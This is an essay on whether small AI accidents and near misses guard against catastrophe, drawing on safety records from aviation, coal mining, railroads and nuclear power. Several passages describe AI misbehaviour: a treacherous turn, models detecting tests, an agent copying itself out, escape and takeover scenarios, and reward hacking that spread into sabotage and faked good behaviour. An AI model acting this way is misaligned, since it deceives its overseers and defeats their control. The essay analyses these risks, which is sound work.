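# Would small AI accidents prevent a large one? Learning from near misses and the shape of catastrophic risk

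## The two views and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail often, but so far mostly on a small scale, as when a chatbot gives bad advice or a program that writes software deletes the wrong files. Researchers, economists and regulators disagree about what such failures imply for the chance of a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some expect the small failures to make a catastrophe unlikely, since each one gives developers and users something to correct. Others think that the systems capable of catastrophe would give no useful failure to correct until it was too late. A government that accepts the first view can leave firms to learn from their mistakes, while one that accepts the second has to act before the mistakes happen.

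### The learning view and the sudden view

The learning view treats AI as a technology much like earlier ones. Engineers made airliners safe largely by flying less safe ones, working out what went wrong and changing the design. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals as industries that already collect reports of failures, partly in order to learn from them. AI is spreading into more settings than any of these, so it should produce more failures and more lessons. On this view, a system able to do enormous harm would have less capable predecessors, and people would catch those first. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, pass through intermediate crises well before everyone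 dies.

The sudden view holds that the systems behind the worst outcomes won't first fail in a relevant way that people survive. In this scenario, AI earns money and its faults look like nuisances until a system strong enough to overpower humanity does so. The science writer Tom Chivers, quoted on Marginal Revolution, expects AI to boost the economy enormously and still sees a real chance that it kills everyone. Many people who hold this view have in mind a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and acts against its developers once it is strong enough to succeed. They also assume a danger point, a level of capability beyond which nobody could reverse a failure. The view's best-known defender, Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that humanity has to get alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) right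 on the first critical try.

Some people agree with parts of both views. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI catastrophe may well come as an abrupt coup, but disagrees with him about how much people can learn beforehand. He can hold both positions because the dispute involves more than one question.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

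An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its developers or users authorised. Wei and Heim mention one in which a system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. If a permission check added the day before had blocked the deletion, the event would have been a near miss.

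Published definitions are not the same as the ones used here, and Wei and Heim found no consensus as of July 2025. They differ mainly on whether harm has to occur for an event to count as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", and near misses count as hazards. The most severe category is the "AI disaster", which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, by contrast includes "near harm" events among its incidents and uses "issue" for a harm that has not yet occurred or been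 detected (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*).

Whether an event counts as an incident depends on the definition used. Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, copies its own files to an outside server during a routine job. An engineer notices within the hour and deletes the copy, and nobody is harmed. In the broad sense this is both an incident and a near miss. The OECD would call it a hazard, and the AI Incident Database could list it as an incident. It would not be a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, which requires a result such as a death, serious damage or an infringement of fundamental-rights law. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event. Three involve death, injury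 or other harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The copying would count under the California law only if the agent had also done this.

These differences matter for the learning view because near misses offer the least harmful way to learn, while the law mostly requires reports of harm. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, says that not every near miss will meet the threshold for formal reporting and that voluntary channels generally suit such events better. Relying on voluntary reports does not by itself defeat the learning view. McGregor and colleagues describe a similar division in American aviation, where operators must always report accidents but report lesser incidents voluntarily unless an authority compels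 them.

### Warning shots, takeover and p(doom)

A warning shot is an incident or near miss striking enough to change what developers, the public or governments do about a larger danger. Whether an event qualifies depends on the audience as much as on the event. The essay *Warning shots* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. An American admiral dismissed it as a hunk of iron that almost anyone could launch. The Soviet test of an intercontinental missile two months earlier had made little impression on the American public, but Sputnik alarmed people, and the space race followed.

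How large a change has to be is a matter of choice. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked for an event that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI. He imagined a system about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but is stopped after taking over only North Korea. One commenter called this bar too high, since COVID-19 would probably not pass it as a warning about worse pandemics. The commenter also expected many lesser shocks, such as AI employees that embezzle funds and AI assistants that threaten their users.

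Takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. For example, a group of AI systems might run a country's power grid, data centres and weapons, and people might no longer be able to switch the systems off or overrule them. The North Korean story describes a takeover that failed, and people could learn from it only because it failed. Takeover differs from a mere loss of control because it is irreversible. If a model evades its developer's monitoring for a weekend before engineers shut it down, that is a loss of control but not a takeover.

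P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. People who quote such numbers do not always estimate the same thing. Christiano, for instance, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That is an average loss, and a 20% average loss could come from a one-in-five chance of losing everything or from the certainty of losing a fifth. Christiano added that the figure includes his uncertainty about whether alignment fails at all, and that he would expect a loss close to 100% if it failed as badly as possible. His number is therefore much closer to a chance of losing nearly everything than to a certain but modest loss.

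### Smooth and two-peaked spreads of harm

The two ways of reaching a 20% loss involve differently shaped distributions of harm, and much of the argument is about that shape. Each distribution covers many possible futures, sorted by the worst harm AI does in each. In a smooth distribution, harms of every size occur, and larger ones are steadily rarer. The worst harm is some fraud and broken software in many futures, a disaster that kills thousands in fewer, one that kills millions in fewer still, and extinction in the fewest. In a two-peaked (bimodal) distribution, most futures have either minor harm or catastrophe, with little in between. Chivers describes something like two peaks, while Cowen's intermediate crises fit the smooth distribution better.

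They fit it only loosely, though, because the shape of the spread shows how common middling outcomes are across possible futures, not what happens first within any one of them. Even if the overall spread is smooth, a future could end in extinction without a middling disaster along the way. And even if the spread has two peaks, every future could contain thousands of minor incidents. Anyone who infers safety from a smooth spread also has to assume that the middling harms come earlier and have the same causes as the large one.

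People can also confuse the spread of outcomes with the spread of opinions about p(doom). If half the people in a room put p(doom) at 1% and the other half at 50%, opinion has two peaks, yet every person may believe in a smooth spread of harms. Opinion has a single peak if everyone says 10%, but they may all still expect either a boom or extinction, with nothing between. A survey showing that experts disagree about p(doom) is therefore not evidence that medium-sized disasters are unlikely.

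### Occurrence, learning and transfer

People who argue about whether small failures protect against a large one often conflate three questions: whether small failures will occur, whether people will learn from them, and whether those lessons apply to the catastrophic case. The argument for the learning view works only if the answer to all three is yes. A no to any of them does not show that catastrophe is likely, since AI might turn out safe for some unrelated reason.

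Hardly anyone now doubts that small AI accidents will happen, especially after the AI agent incidents of 2026. People still disagree about whether there will be survivable failures of the frightening kind, in which a system deliberately works against people. Kokotajlo doubted it because he saw only a narrow range of ability between a system too weak to scare anyone and one too strong to fail at takeover, and he thought a system within that range would probably wait before acting.

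Learning can mean that engineers repair a fault or that the public and governments change their minds, and either can happen without the other. The learning process, as engineers carry it out, starts with a survivable failure, which they detect, diagnose and repair, and ends when the repair is in use across the industry. The time this takes is the fix cycle. Changing minds may be harder. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study according to which sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. The figure concerns a hypothetical disaster, and people may react quite differently to a real one. It is also little evidence about repair, because engineers can fix a dangerous product without holding any opinion about extinction.

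Most of the disagreement is about transfer, which can fail even between ordinary accidents. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) describe a hypothetical electricity company whose AI software shuts down several power plants after someone feeds it false data by mistake, blacking out the region. The company adds a filter for bad data. A year later, during a heat wave, the new version causes another blackout by driving the turbines past their physical limits, because nobody had told it to allow for wear. The company had detected, diagnosed and repaired the first fault correctly, but the repair did nothing to prevent the second blackout.

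The worry goes further in the catastrophic case, because the system itself might be trying to defeat the repair. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. He accepts the first, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can already build toy models of alignment failure and study deception in advance. The essay *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes a similar point about OpenAI's successive models. The methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers need only manage each step from one model to the next. A reply compares this to guarding your money against a very intelligent thief while you keep making him more intelligent. Each new wall or decoy delays him for a while, but he also learns from it. The stepwise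 argument seems strong as long as each model's faults show, but much weaker if some model successfully hides them. The record so far is not enough to settle the matter, because it covers only models below the danger point.

### What "market-like" means

The learning view usually relies on a market-like learning process, in which many actors try things separately, suffer some of the harm when they fail and copy what works, without a central planner. Suppose that several hundred firms each choose a coding agent. One firm's agent mistakenly deletes a week's work, and the firm changes supplier. The old supplier adds automatic backups to win customers back, its rivals do the same, and within a few months the whole industry has the safeguard without anyone having required it. Few real industries are entirely market-like. Aviation, the favourite example, combines competing airlines with a legal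 duty to report accidents.

Such a process corrects faults that harm someone. Christiano expects that firms will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. Customers leave a supplier whose agent deletes their files, but have no such reason to leave one whose agent does excellent work and would betray them only after the danger point.

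## How small accidents are supposed to make AI safer

Customers dropping a bad supplier is only part of how accidents lead to safety, and a failure in American hospitals shows more of the process. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why. The model learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In the tests it could therefore rely partly on the doctor's own conclusion, but a prediction is useful only before the doctor has reached that conclusion.

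### From a failure to a lasting repair

People can learn from a failure only if they are still able to act afterward. The sepsis tool met this condition, whatever harm it did to individual patients, because hospitals could stop relying on it. But Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated five technological risks, point out that some trials expose the entire globe at once and that some errors are partly or wholly irreversible. A contaminated aquifer, for example, can take centuries to recover. An AI failure could also be too large to learn from if one system served everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale.

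Somebody then has to notice the failure and connect it with the system that caused it. This is difficult when the harm is slow. Morone and Woodhouse report that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and that the evidence against lead and asbestos took even longer. A car crash is usually easy to connect with the car, but researchers still disagree about how social media recommendation algorithms affect users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media. They also warn that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it mostly contains failures that journalists found interesting.

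Next, somebody has to find the cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that societies have tended to manage risks better when they had clearly identified the causal mechanism, even if the technology was new. Epic's tool fits this pattern. Few people had experience with such tools, but the fault was obvious to anyone who looked at the antibiotics variable.

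A developer who knows what caused an accident still has to fix the cause without creating a new fault. Nichols and Wildavsky point out in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each safety device added to a nuclear plant interacts with other parts, sometimes in ways that threaten safe operation. AI developers face the same problem. Suppose a chatbot keeps helping criminals write fraudulent emails because it can't tell them from honest marketers. The developer could give it access to each user's personal data to help it judge their intentions, but that would give thieves a new way to steal the data.

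The repair also has to reach everyone else who has the fault. That may be easy for the most advanced models, since perhaps five companies do frontier research, as the commentator SE Gyges notes in *Against Doom & Pause AI*. It is harder among the many organisations that use the models, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and hospitals or banks may be unwilling or legally unable to share the records that would explain a failure. Each sector may have to learn some of the same lessons itself.

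Finally, the repair has to prevent larger failures as well as the one that prompted it. The sepsis tool showed that developers shouldn't train a predictive model on information it won't have in use, and this applies to any such model, whatever the stakes. But that lesson doesn't help with a model that performs well in tests because it can detect that it is being tested.

The learning view is attractive even though every step can fail, because frequent small accidents can make up for an unreliable process. Suppose that noticing a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and spreading the repair each succeed 80% of the time. All four succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). But if the same fault causes five separate failures, and success in one case is independent of success in the others, the chance that at least one leads to a repair in general use is about 93%. Repetition can't make up for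 an obstacle that recurs each time, such as nobody keeping the records that would reveal the fault. It also doesn't help with the step from small failures to large ones, so engineers would learn no more about deceptive models from a hundred failed sepsis tools than from one.

### Trial and error against trial without error

The best-known general argument for learning from accidents comes from the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gases. Within days, in a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that the accident did not justify a rule against trying anything without a guarantee of safety. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a rule. He argued that people find out what is wrong with a new design largely by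 using it. Early models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because somebody has already run into the faults. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from and leave more errors uncorrected. He added that proving in advance that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because investigators have to rule out one imagined hazard after another.

Wildavsky developed the argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means preventing harms, typically through central regulation that slows trials down. Resilience means being able to recover from harms and do better next time, and it relies on many people making quick trials of their own. The sociologist James Short reports in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) that Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it.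 If either condition is missing, Wildavsky thinks prevention may do more harm than good.

The abstract of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* says that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He held that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks. This works only if a part can fail without bringing down the rest, a condition that matters a good deal for AI. In his letter he recommended relying on a variety of energy sources, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. Short adds that backups protect a system only if they fail independently.

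AI products often don't meet that condition. If a hundred firms build a hundred products on the same model, they may look like a hundred separate trials, but a fault in the model can affect all of them on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar comparison with the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and this is partly why they want many competing models. Because a few companies dominate frontier research, repairs spread faster, but an early failure is less likely to be small.

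Reviewers of the book also questioned how much of modern safety comes from trial and error. Short argues that scientists discovered many hazards by careful monitoring, and that public health improved partly because governments did more to prevent harm than Wildavsky's preferences seem to allow. He also objects that the people harmed by an error are often not those who gain from the trial. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, was more sympathetic. He thought that good risk management needs both anticipation and resilience, but that anticipation is difficult or impossible with unfamiliar technologies. This partly supports Wildavsky on AI, since nobody can list in advance everything that a new kind of agent will do wrong. But a harm can be both impossible to predict and impossible to recover from, and Wildavsky's preference for resilience depends on recovery.

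### Errors that end the trials

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes endurable risks, which people can recover from or learn to live with, from terminal ones, which kill their victims or permanently cripple them. A risk is existential if it is terminal for humanity as a whole. He argues that humanity learned to deal with disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl, influenza and both world wars by trial and error. These were terrible, but they left most of humanity alive and able to change its ways. With an existential risk, nobody can wait to see what goes wrong, limit the damage and do better next time.

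He gives the first atomic bomb as an example. Some people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but nobody could have safely found out by trying it, because if the atmosphere had ignited, no one would have survived to correct the mistake. The physicists had to rely on calculation, which they could do because they understood the relevant physics fairly well. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a trained model will do.

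Bostrom identifies cases in which no one can learn from the final error, so all the learning has to come from earlier, smaller ones. His argument doesn't refute Wildavsky on steam engines or sepsis tools, and Wildavsky's complaint about imagined hazards still has some force here. If the possibility of a terminal error were enough to stop a technology, it would stop nearly every technology, because people can always imagine such an error. Anyone who applies Bostrom's argument to AI therefore needs a reason to think AI in particular can produce one. Those who hold the sudden view offer the treacherous turn and the danger point.

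Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The kind of uncertainty is similar, but astronomers could track the asteroid without bringing it any closer, whereas AI developers learn about more capable systems mainly by building them.

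Morone and Woodhouse suggest an alternative to both waiting for accidents and forbidding trials. They found that the United States had a fairly intelligent, if incomplete, process for regulating toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering, though they had expected to find that it had botched the job. Regulators added protections to limit the damage from an accident, sometimes assumed the worst, and tested for dangers instead of waiting for experience to reveal them. They acknowledge that luck may explain part of the good record. Still, their cases show that people can learn about errors without suffering the full consequences. AI researchers do something similar when they give a model a chance to cheat or escape in a sealed environment. The results are useful if the model would behave in roughly the same way outside.

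### The argument applied to AI

*AI as Normal Technology* is the fullest statement of the learning view for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the main responsibility for preventing accidents to the firms that develop and deploy AI. They think market forces will often give these firms enough reason to be careful, and that regulation should fill the gaps. For example, after automated trading appeared to contribute to the "flash crash" of 2010, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. AI systems could have similar safeguards, such as automatic shutdown when a measurement passes a limit, or permissions that give an agent access only to what its task requires.

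Slow adoption is a large part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Firms and public agencies take up AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, which gives people time to correct faults before much depends on the system. Developers of self-driving cars spent more than two decades driving them, collecting data and improving them, because safety limited how far each round could expand. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same gradual process for any system that might one day make consequential decisions. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

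This is a good argument about robots that misunderstand orders, since they would fail the easy tests. It is weaker for a system that understands its orders and the tests well enough to pass while pursuing a different goal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception and add defences outside the model. Whether these methods improve as fast as models' ability to deceive is an empirical question, and it can't be settled by looking at slow adoption in hospitals or banks. A developer can use a new model in its own research before any outside customer has tested it.

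Narayanan and Kapoor's market evidence also depends on regulators as well as customers. They observe that Waymo, the self-driving company with the best safety results, pulled ahead, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which took more risks, fell behind. They think safety was part of the cause. With so few companies the pattern proves little, and Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, which only a regulator could take away. Narayanan and Kapoor name three ways their optimism about accidents could fail: competition might be so intense that firms neglect safety, a deploying firm might be so large that its failure takes much of civilisation with it, or an agent might escape from an obscure user and copy itself. They answer the last mainly by arguing that catastrophic misalignment is speculative and that defences outside the model would help contain it.

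Developers have made a related case for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models instead of waiting for one large release. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond* argues that this gives the public and governments time to adapt and lets the company learn quickly from each release. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. But the statement also says that the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment might shift at some point, and that the company would then change its plans for continuous deployment. It doesn't specify what evidence would show that the balance had shifted.

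Some people in online discussions of AI safety say that the usual interest in warning shots is misplaced, and that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can try to reproduce a real failure and test countermeasures on it. Air crash investigators work this way, and they don't need each crash to persuade anyone that aircraft should be safe. On this view, accidents can be useful even though sceptics may hardly change their estimates after a disaster. But the argument depends entirely on diagnosis, because engineers who can't work out what caused a failure gain little from a detailed record of it.

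### Apollo 1 and the dispute over diagnosis

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky deny that AI engineers can do what crash investigators do. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI failures with the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable source, a silver-plated copper wire near a cooling pipe that was prone to leaks. A door had worn away the wire's insulation. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse. The crew couldn't open the hatch without first releasing the cabin pressure, and the controls for that were behind the flames. NASA later sent seven Apollo crews to land on the moon, and six succeeded.

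Soares and Yudkowsky argue that when a model misbehaves, its developer doesn't have a faulty part to look for, such as a wire, and instead retrains the model until the bad behaviour is rare. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide. They say that nobody has analysed in detail what goes wrong inside the model, and that nobody can, because developers grow these systems through training instead of designing their parts. They compare AI companies to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison.

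The Apollo case supports them less than it first appears to. By their own account, the engineers found only a probable source for the fire. That was enough, because NASA could change the hatch, the cabin atmosphere and the materials without being certain of the source. AI engineers can likewise restrict what an agent can damage without knowing why it misbehaved. But a capable agent pursuing a goal may look for a way around its restrictions, which a fire cannot do.

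Work from 2025 also shows that "nobody can" is too strong. In April of that year OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it strikingly sycophantic. In May the company blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. It also admitted that its checks before release had included no specific test for sycophancy. This diagnosis of a real accident suggests specific repairs, but it only explains which part of the training probably went wrong, not what changed inside the model.

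Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models they had trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In June, researchers at OpenAI traced this behaviour partly to a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a toxic persona. Adjusting that pattern made the misbehaviour stronger or weaker, and a small amount of further training on good examples largely removed it. This comes much closer to finding the specific cause. However, the researchers had caused the fault deliberately and had an unaffected model for comparison, which are considerable advantages that someone investigating an unexplained accident would not have.

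An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 supports both sides. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks the company had actually used. It learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage code and fake good behaviour, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This closely matches what Soares and Yudkowsky say retraining does. But the researchers had identified the cause and could act on it. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the cheating largely stopped leading to the other misconduct.

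People can also disagree about the cause of an accident for reasons that have little to do with engineering. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI system into helping to make a biological weapon. The developers might conclude that the system was too stupid to notice the trick and that they should build a more intelligent one. Soares and Yudkowsky also point to COVID-19. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, and as of August 2025, experiments that make viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted around the world. Soares and Yudkowsky think that even a remote chance of a leak should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. If they are right, uncertainty about the cause wasn't the only obstacle to a ban, and a better explanation of an AI accident might also change little.

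The worse the harm a fault can cause, the better its diagnosis has to be. Suppose retraining reduces a fault to one task in 100,000, but users give the model ten million tasks a day, so the fault still appears about a hundred times a day. Users and developers can tolerate that while they look for the cause if the fault is flattering someone or deleting a file that has a backup, but even one occurrence is too many if the fault is an irreversible act. The measured rate may also be too low if the model behaves better when it detects a test, and then only understanding the cause would show that the fault was gone.

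## What other industries show about learning from near misses

Researchers have used long records of what goes wrong at airlines, coal mines, railroads and nuclear plants to measure how much organisations learn. Most find some learning, but less from near misses than from accidents. This matters for AI because near misses may be the only direct lessons anyone gets about an AI takeover.

### Airlines and confidential reporting

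In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes in return for leniency. Many didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, as a neutral party, took over collecting the reports.

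NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes the names from each report. The FAA waives its penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. ASMS Pro's *Near-Misses Lessons for Aviation Safety Managers*, a blog post by a software vendor, credits this waiver with thousands of reports a year that people might not otherwise have made. That is plausible, but nobody can count the reports that people would have withheld.

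Flying did become safer. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) gives accident rates for a dozen large US airlines, counting any event with a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. Alaska Airlines' rate fell from 95.5 to 3.3. But most of this improvement can't be credited to the reporting system, because American's rate had already fallen to 7.7 by the late 1960s, years before the system existed. By then, jets had replaced propeller aircraft and airlines were already learning from crashes.

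*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) is a more direct test. It used records from 1990 to 2007, which covered 64 US airlines according to a press release on Newswise. It compared each airline with itself over time so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near misses with an obvious danger, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. They did not improve after near misses that looked harmless, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been standing still. Accidents were rare enough in this period that the statistical model could have missed a small benefit, but the contrast between the two kinds of near miss is hard to dismiss.

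In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, a summary of the same research, Madsen says people learn from a near miss only if it fits a recognised category and they know that category has caused accidents before. Both conditions are troubling for AI. No AI system has ever caused a catastrophe, so the most important near misses would belong to a category with no past accidents, the kind airlines tended to ignore.

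Even with good data, a near miss can be ambiguous. The Georgetown summary describes a month of surveillance at four airports. No aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of colliding. This happened 21 times at Atlanta and five times at Memphis, but Atlanta handled far more traffic. Per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, the rate was about eight at Atlanta and thirty at Memphis. The higher rate could be a sign of danger, or it could show that the people at Memphis were good at working close together.

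Aviation has also failed to act on near misses that were frequent and plainly dangerous. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport (DCA), killing 67 people. Investigators then counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021 on which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. *Near Misses are Crystal Balls*, from ThinkReliability, a firm that sells training in accident analysis, describes the years of near misses as squandered chances to act. The records existed before the collision and the helicopter route stayed open, though hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was.

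### Coal mines and railroads

Airlines crash too rarely for anyone to measure precisely how long a lesson lasts, but coal mines have more fatal accidents to study. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) analysed fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents, according to a summary from BYU, Madsen's university. A fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then faded and was gone after about five years. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7%, and only for a year. Madsen suspects that staff turnover, which averaged 37% a year, explains much of the forgetting, although he couldn't establish the reason from his data.

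The 85% figure is probably based on few accidents. A typical mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years, so 938 typical mines would have only seven or eight more in total over the following two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines that have already had a fatal accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average, which would raise these numbers, but the estimate still deserves some caution.

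Madsen also found that a fatal accident at one mine made one at any other US mine 2.5 to 3% less likely. This small effect may save more lives than the large effect at the original mine, because it applies to many more mines. If 1,000 other mines are operating, they would have about four fatal accidents a year between them, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent one every ten years for as long as it lasts. An 85% reduction at a single typical mine would prevent one about every 300 years. Most of the benefit of an accident therefore depends on whether the lesson reaches other organisations.

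Research on railroads suggests that companies often learn lessons from accidents through outsiders. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads learned mainly from their own experience when their accident rates were close to the level they aspired to, but when the rates were far from that level, they learned less from their own experience and more from other railroads'. *My Accident or Yours* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later analysis of the same industry and period, found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. They learned these lessons largely through regulation and the recommendations of outside investigators. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are too important for organisations to learn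 from on their own.

This counts against the purely market-like version of the learning view, in which firms copy whatever works for their rivals. It doesn't refute that version, because the period was unusual. Congress largely deregulated the railroads in 1980, and many of them later merged. The railroads' record on near misses is not encouraging either. The Association of American Railroads conceded in its *Railroad Workplace Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) that talks on a confidential reporting system had moved more slowly than the industry would prefer. One sticking point, which aviation had dealt with half a century earlier, has been when a railroad may still discipline a worker over an event that the worker reported.

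### How nuclear engineers measure a near miss

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open, letting coolant escape. Rod Adams, introducing the shift supervisor Mike Derivan's account, *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014), notes that the event began almost exactly as the accident at Three Mile Island did eighteen months later. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and the crew closed off the leak in time. A senior engineer at the manufacturer then warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning got lost inside the company. Valves of this kind stuck open nine times at the company's plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and the company didn't tell its customers.

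The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979 to catch such events. A precursor is an event that could lead to reactor core damage if other things also went wrong. Analysts take what happened as given and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and has two independent backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If operators could restore power in time in nine out of ten such cases, the chance of core damage, given the power loss, is 1 in 100,000. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page gives the usual threshold as one in a million for a precursor and one in a thousand for a significant event.

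This method lets the NRC rank near misses by how close they came to an accident, which airlines and mines can seldom do. Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per thousand years of reactor operation. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 fell to about 0.16. Precursors were about as frequent but less serious, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems and added protection after Three Mile Island. But he also warns that the programme changed its methods so often that its reports should not be used to infer an overall trend in risk.

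The number of incidents can fall much more than the risk does. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years of the programme. An earlier NRC report had counted 138 in a decade. But two of the 74 events account for about 65% of the total risk, so preventing the other 72 would have removed only about a third of it.

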